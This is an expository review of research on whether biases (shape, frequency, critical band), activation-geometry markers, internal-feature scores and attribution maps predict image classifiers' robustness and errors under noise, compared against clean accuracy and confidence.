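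| AugMix | 0.30 | 3 | 50.8% | 4 | 1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 4 | 59.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 5 | 28.8% | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences sum to 22, so r is −0.1 and shape bias seems useless as a predictor. Excluding the adversarially trained network raises r to 0.8, which makes shape bias look like an excellent predictor. Five networks are far too few to support either conclusion, but the full study had the same problem.

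### Shape, frequency and critical bands in 48 networks

Researchers have suggested that networks generalise badly because they rely on texture, on high frequencies or on too wide a band of frequencies. If so, measuring these biases should reveal which networks are robust. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on 48 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet. Earlier studies had often mixed architectures, so the correlations they found could have come from differences in architecture rather than the biases. Some published accuracies had also been measured with inconsistent preprocessing, so Gavrikov and Keuper reran every test on one system.

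Fifteen of the networks came from a series with adversarial training, 12 used augmentation and 10 used modern training recipes. Six used contrastive training, and three were trained on pictures with altered textures. The other two were the original network and one with random, frozen filters. The robustness score was the average accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard to classify, so the score doesn't measure only robustness to corruption.

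The study measures all the biases from the networks' predictions on altered images, so it tests explanations of which cues a network uses without examining its internal activations.

| Bias | Relation to the robustness score |
|---|---|
| Shape bias | Robustness rises and then falls among adversarially trained networks; no significant relation among the others |
| Accuracy on low frequencies | Negative among adversarially trained networks, moderately positive among the others, and no meaningful relation overall |
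| Accuracy on high frequencies | Positive overall, but levels off or reverses at higher values |
| Width of the critical band | Strong overall, with narrower bands going with more robustness, but many exceptions |
| Centre of the critical band | None |
| Peak sensitivity to noise | Strongly positive among adversarially trained networks, but most networks have the same value |

Whether using low frequencies goes with more or less robustness depends on how a network was trained. An analyst who had studied only augmented networks might conclude that using low frequencies makes a network more robust, while one who had studied only adversarially trained networks would conclude that it makes a network less robust. Neither rule would reliably predict the robustness of a network whose training was unknown.

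The result for high frequencies rests on small differences. Most of the networks kept 3% or less of their clean accuracy on images that contained only high frequencies, and the best recognised only about a tenth of the photographs. A rank correlation does not reflect the size of these differences, so it can be high even if the measure barely separates most networks. Gavrikov and Keuper also warn that the networks may be exploiting accidental regularities in the dataset.

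The width of the critical band also doesn't fully account for differences in robustness, since at least a dozen networks had the same measured width, 4.74, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C ranged from 37.8% to 55.3%. A few of the correlations may also be due to chance. Six biases, four kinds of test and three groupings of the networks make 72 comparisons, and about four of them would be significant at the 5% level even if no bias mattered.

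Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of these biases is enough on its own to predict how well a network generalises, but they leave open whether a combination might do better. The study is good evidence against the simple versions of these explanations, particularly because it covers many kinds of training. It is weaker evidence for the correlations that remained, since nobody chose a rule in advance and tested it on new networks.

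Clean accuracy was a strong predictor, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, leaving out adversarial attacks and one test with altered textures. But the original network and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix differ by 18 points on ImageNet-C despite having almost the same clean accuracy, 76.2% and 75.8%. The low-frequency measure does separate these two, at 0.63 and 0.84, but an adversarially trained network with a value of 0.78 reached only 30.7% on ImageNet-C. Knowing that only one of the two networks had trained on altered images would have been a better guide, without any measurement.

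### The geometry of clean activations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for markers of generalization failure. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood how the two were connected. On this view, a marker can be useful without explaining the mechanism.

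Their markers describe the cloud of points that one class's clean images form in the last hidden layer. A simple measure of such a cloud is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances along the cloud's independent directions. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, so the cloud behaves as if it had two dimensions. Chou and colleagues' effective dimension is similar but gives more weight to the points that matter for separating classes. Their second marker, effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when the network squeezes a class into a tighter cloud without making the classes easier to separate.

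In the main experiment, Chou and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with two training algorithms and many combinations of settings. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on clean test images. The researchers then froze each network, trained a new final layer on classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on the new classes only weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension, effective utility and the participation ratio predicted it much better, and networks with more compressed clouds did worse.

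Chou and colleagues then tried the markers on networks that other people had trained, which is a stronger test. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for each of 20 architectures, and v2 always has the higher accuracy on ImageNet. They predicted which version would do better on nine other datasets, but only when both markers clearly favoured the same version, which happened for 14 of the 20 pairs. The markers were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%, while choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%.

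The 36-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because the markers favoured v1 in 13 of the 14 pairs. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 cases, or 67%. Nobody would have known to do that beforehand, so the markers are of some use, but their lead over this rule comes entirely from one architecture. Eight of the 14 pairs also belong to a single family, RegNet, and on the largest vision transformer the markers were right for only one dataset out of nine. Other measures of the same clouds scored between 62% and 76%, so the choice of these two markers doesn't seem to matter much.

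The most important result for noise is in the appendix, where Chou and colleagues test the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and show results for Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Clean accuracy was the strongest predictor, but it sometimes failed. The link between compressed clouds and poor performance did not carry over to these images, and the pattern of correlations differed between corruptions.

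A likely reason is that recognising new classes requires information the network didn't need during training, which compression may have removed from the last hidden layer. Corrupted images still belong to the original classes, and a tighter cloud can even make those classes easier to separate. A marker for one kind of failure should therefore be tested again before it is used for the other.

Clean accuracy may also have predicted robustness more easily in this experiment because all the networks were trained with the same simple augmentation, random crops and flips. The study therefore left out differences in augmentation, which separated the two ResNet-50s by 18 points.

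### Internal features against confidence

Predicting which images a network will misclassify is a separate problem. Within one network and one corruption, clean accuracy and severity are the same for every image, so the main baseline for judging internal explanations is the network's confidence on each image.

A classifier's confidence has been hard to beat as a predictor of its errors for years. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many methods on several sources of failure and found that a simple confidence score did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that on medical images without added noise, none of the advanced methods, including scores based on intermediate activations, consistently beat confidence. According to the review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information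 Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), elaborate scores still rarely do better. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), which bases its score on human-understandable concepts, also treats confidence as the standard to beat.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect activations to reveal more about errors than confidence does. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is a single number, while the last hidden layer of the vision transformer they studied has 768 activations. When those activations change slightly, confidence is affected by the change along only one direction and not by changes along the other 767. Those other directions could contain signs of an error, but it doesn't follow that they do.

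The CANARY method measures how unusual an image is for the class the network predicts. It takes the last hidden layer's activations for the training images that the network classified correctly, and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. These directions mostly separate the classes, and the network's confidence already reflects that separation. CANARY then removes the same directions from a new image's activations and measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.

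Next, CANARY converts both this distance and the confidence into a share between 0 and 1, by comparison with clean images that the network got right. A confidence share of 0.2 means that only 20% of those images had lower confidence. The final score is

w ln(confidence share) + (1 − w) ln(distance share)

where a low distance share means an unusually large distance. Shin and Kim chose w on clean images, and it came out between 0.70 and 0.95. With w = 0.95, an image with shares of 0.20 and 0.01 scores −1.76, and one with shares of 0.18 and 0.50 scores −1.66. The first image counts as riskier despite its slightly higher confidence. With so much weight on confidence, the distance mainly decides between images whose confidence is nearly equal.

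They tested the method on all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C and on two collections of unusual natural pictures. The table shows average AUROC for three networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Best score from features without CANARY | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8106 |
| Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of unusual activations | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
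| CANARY (confidence and distance) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Every score based on internal features alone did worse than confidence. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Combining confidence with CANARY's distance improved AUROC by 0.001 to 0.009, so the combined score correctly ranked one to nine more of every 1,000 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction.

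The gain looks larger if the classifier can decline to answer. The excess error that comes from ranking images imperfectly fell by 11% for EfficientNet-B4, 7% for ConvNeXt-B and under 1% for the transformer. Shin and Kim also found that, across five networks, the combination matched or beat confidence on this measure in 382 of 385 conditions. A small, dependable gain may be worth having in a deployed system, particularly since the method needs no retraining.

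This is close to a fair test because Shin and Kim set everything using clean images. The only overlap is that ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of the validation photographs they used to choose w, and tuning one weight leaves little room for overfitting. However, the gains were largest on the natural pictures and smaller on the synthetic corruptions, which are more relevant to noise analysis.

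CIFAR-100 was an exception. On its corrupted images, fDBD, a score based on distances to the boundaries between classes, reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on two networks, compared with 0.79 for confidence. It also beat CANARY there. But on the ImageNet networks, fDBD's AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of confidence, so an analyst couldn't rely on it without first testing it on the classifier being studied.

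Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error if the image's activations look typical of the wrong class. Noise can cause this kind of error by creating false evidence for another class. CANARY also measures only how unusual the activations are and doesn't identify a cause. These studies don't make this comparison for the more detailed explanations in earlier sections, such as critical pathways.

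### Attribution maps as forecasts

Few studies appear to test how well attribution maps predict errors under noise compared with the classifier's confidence. Researchers more often use attribution to explain known errors. *Less is More* (2025), for example, searches a misclassified image for a compact region that, when revealed, makes the classifier score the correct class above the wrong one. This can help diagnose the error, but the search needs the correct label, so it can't detect errors when the label is unknown.

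*PhaseWin* (2026) also analyses the wrong label, which an analyst always has. It reveals parts of the image in order of importance and measures how strongly they support the label the model chose. On images already known to be misclassified, it scored about 93% as high as a slower, more exhaustive search, which shows that it can find the evidence behind a wrong answer. Correct answers also have evidence behind them, so predicting failures would require some property of the explanation map that differs between correct and wrong answers.

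One possible predictor of failure is how much attribution falls on the object rather than the background. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the objects in 1,200 clean photographs by hand. They divided the average attribution on the object by the average on the background, then compared this ratio across images classified with low, medium or high confidence. In adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose significantly with confidence for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

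They take this as a sign that these three methods are reliable. It doesn't show that the ratio predicts errors, because they compared the ratio with confidence, not with whether the answer was right. If the ratio followed confidence perfectly, it would add no information. A useful test would check whether, among images with the same confidence, the network makes more mistakes on those with a low ratio. It would also need a way to find the object automatically, since nobody can outline the object in every image by hand before the classifier answers.

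Santos and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks gave more attribution to the object than ordinary ones. They say this might seem to contradict Moayeri and colleagues, who found such networks unusually sensitive to background noise, and they question that study's lack of uncertainty estimates. But in that study, the networks' saliency maps also overlapped the object well, so both studies can be right. A forecast based on attribution to the object would have missed the networks' sensitivity to background noise.

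In the time that integrated gradients needs for one image, an analyst could run the classifier on dozens of noisy copies and count how often the label changes. Attribution maps should therefore have to predict failures better than both that count and the classifier's confidence. The predictions should also stay similar when the analyst changes the attribution method's settings, but many methods give results that vary with their settings.

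### Features linked to high error rates

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) describes Barlow, a method that finds internal features associated with errors. It takes features from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because they are easier for people to interpret than those of an ordinary network. The classifier being investigated can be a different network, and then the features describe the images but not necessarily what that classifier uses.

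Barlow groups the images by their true or predicted class and picks the 20 features most informative about errors in each group. A small decision tree then divides the images by the values of these features. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purses overall, but 41.8% of those with a low value on a feature that seems to detect buckles. This subgroup contained 64% of the errors on purses. The error rate on monasteries was 25 percentage points higher in a subgroup defined by a feature for greenery.

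The purse rule applies only to images already known to show purses, so it can't forecast errors, but a rule based on the predicted class could. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time, rising to 31.8% when a feature for dog collars was low. The published figures imply that a rule flagging ridgeback predictions with a low collar feature would flag 46% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.60, the average of 0.46 and 0.74, if images on the same side of the threshold count as ties.

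That is only slightly better than guessing, and the true figure for new images may be lower because the method chose the feature using the same images. But it would be unfair to call this a failure, since Singla and colleagues say the rules are meant to guide engineers, not to predict failures. An engineer who learns that errors are more common on dogs without collars can collect more photographs of such dogs, even if most of them are classified correctly. The study also used ordinary ImageNet images, where a buckle may be missing from the scene. Noise can stop a feature from responding to a buckle that is there, so Barlow would need a new test on noisy images.

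### Whether people can foresee errors

An explanation could also help indirectly, by letting a person predict errors that no automatic score detects. Singla and colleagues tested part of this idea. In their online study, 312 workers gave 5,971 descriptions and ratings of 1,200 feature visualisations. More than 800 of the visualisations had average ratings above the middle of the scale for both ease of understanding and confidence in the description. They also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, all of whom could describe the features behind at least one of the two groups of errors they inspected. Ten could do so for both groups.

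The practitioners were mostly enthusiastic and suggested remedies, most often collecting more data. But they could already see the error rates, and nobody asked them to predict the network's answers on new images. People can find an explanation clear, and even learn from it, without getting better at predicting mistakes.

A more informative experiment would ask people to predict which new noisy images the network will get wrong. One group would see only each image and the network's confidence, and a second group would also see an explanation. If the second group predicted no better than the first, the explanations would not have helped. A third group should see a plausible explanation taken from another image, because any extra picture might make people look more carefully.

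An audit for hidden weaknesses needs a similar design. The researcher trains some networks with a deliberate fault, such as relying on a faint mark in the corner, and mixes them with normal ones. Auditors then look for the faulty networks without being told what kind of fault to expect, since a hint would make the task much easier than a real investigation, where the cause is unknown. The researcher should also count the normal networks that the auditors wrongly call faulty, because auditors would catch every faulty network if the explanations made all networks look suspicious.

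### Training for smoother attributions

There is some evidence of a closer link between attributions and robustness to noise. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, trained networks to have smoother attribution maps. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

λ Σ (|φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|)

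Here φ(i, j) is the attribution of the pixel at position (i, j), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when neighbouring pixels have very different attributions. The researchers calculated the attributions with a method they call expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training images.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one under strong Gaussian noise, although it had not trained on noisy images. Penalising plain gradients in the same way helped less. However, the penalised network's accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues limited this drop to one percentage point, clean accuracy was 92.5%, but the gain under noise was small, and penalising plain gradients gave a similar gain. The comparison doesn't show whether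 the penalty works better than training on noisy images.

This experiment changed how the network was trained, so it supports the claim that the penalty caused the extra robustness. But the penalty changed the network's weights, which determine both the maps and the response to noise. That change can make the maps smoother and the network more robust without one being a reliable sign of the other.

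Three small networks that each take two pixels as input show the difference. Suppose both pixels are 1 in the clean image, the attributions use a black baseline, and the noise has σ = 0.5 with no clipping.

| Margin | Attributions | Clean margin | Error rate under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 3 and −1 | 2 | 10% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 39% |

The second network has smoother attributions than the first and makes far fewer errors. Its weights are smaller and more even, so pixel noise moves the margin less. Comparing only these two networks would suggest a strong link between smooth attributions and robustness. But the third network has the same attributions as the second and makes far more errors, because its clean margin is small. The attribution map can't show this because it divides up only the change from the black image and leaves out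 the constant −1.8.

To show that smoothness predicts robustness, researchers would have to measure it in networks trained without the penalty, or across different images classified by one network, and then compare it with clean accuracy or confidence as a predictor. Training with the penalty makes this harder, because if every network has smooth maps, smoothness no longer distinguishes between them.

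Erion and colleagues' own results include a counterexample. As they strengthened the penalty, the attribution maps became smoother, but past a certain point accuracy fell to the level of guessing. A network that ignores the image has zero attribution at every pixel, so its map is perfectly smooth.

Adversarially trained networks also give reason to doubt that stable explanations indicate robustness. Bansal and colleagues found that these networks' gradient maps are steadier under noise, but the strongly adversarially trained network had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-C of the five ResNet-50s compared above.
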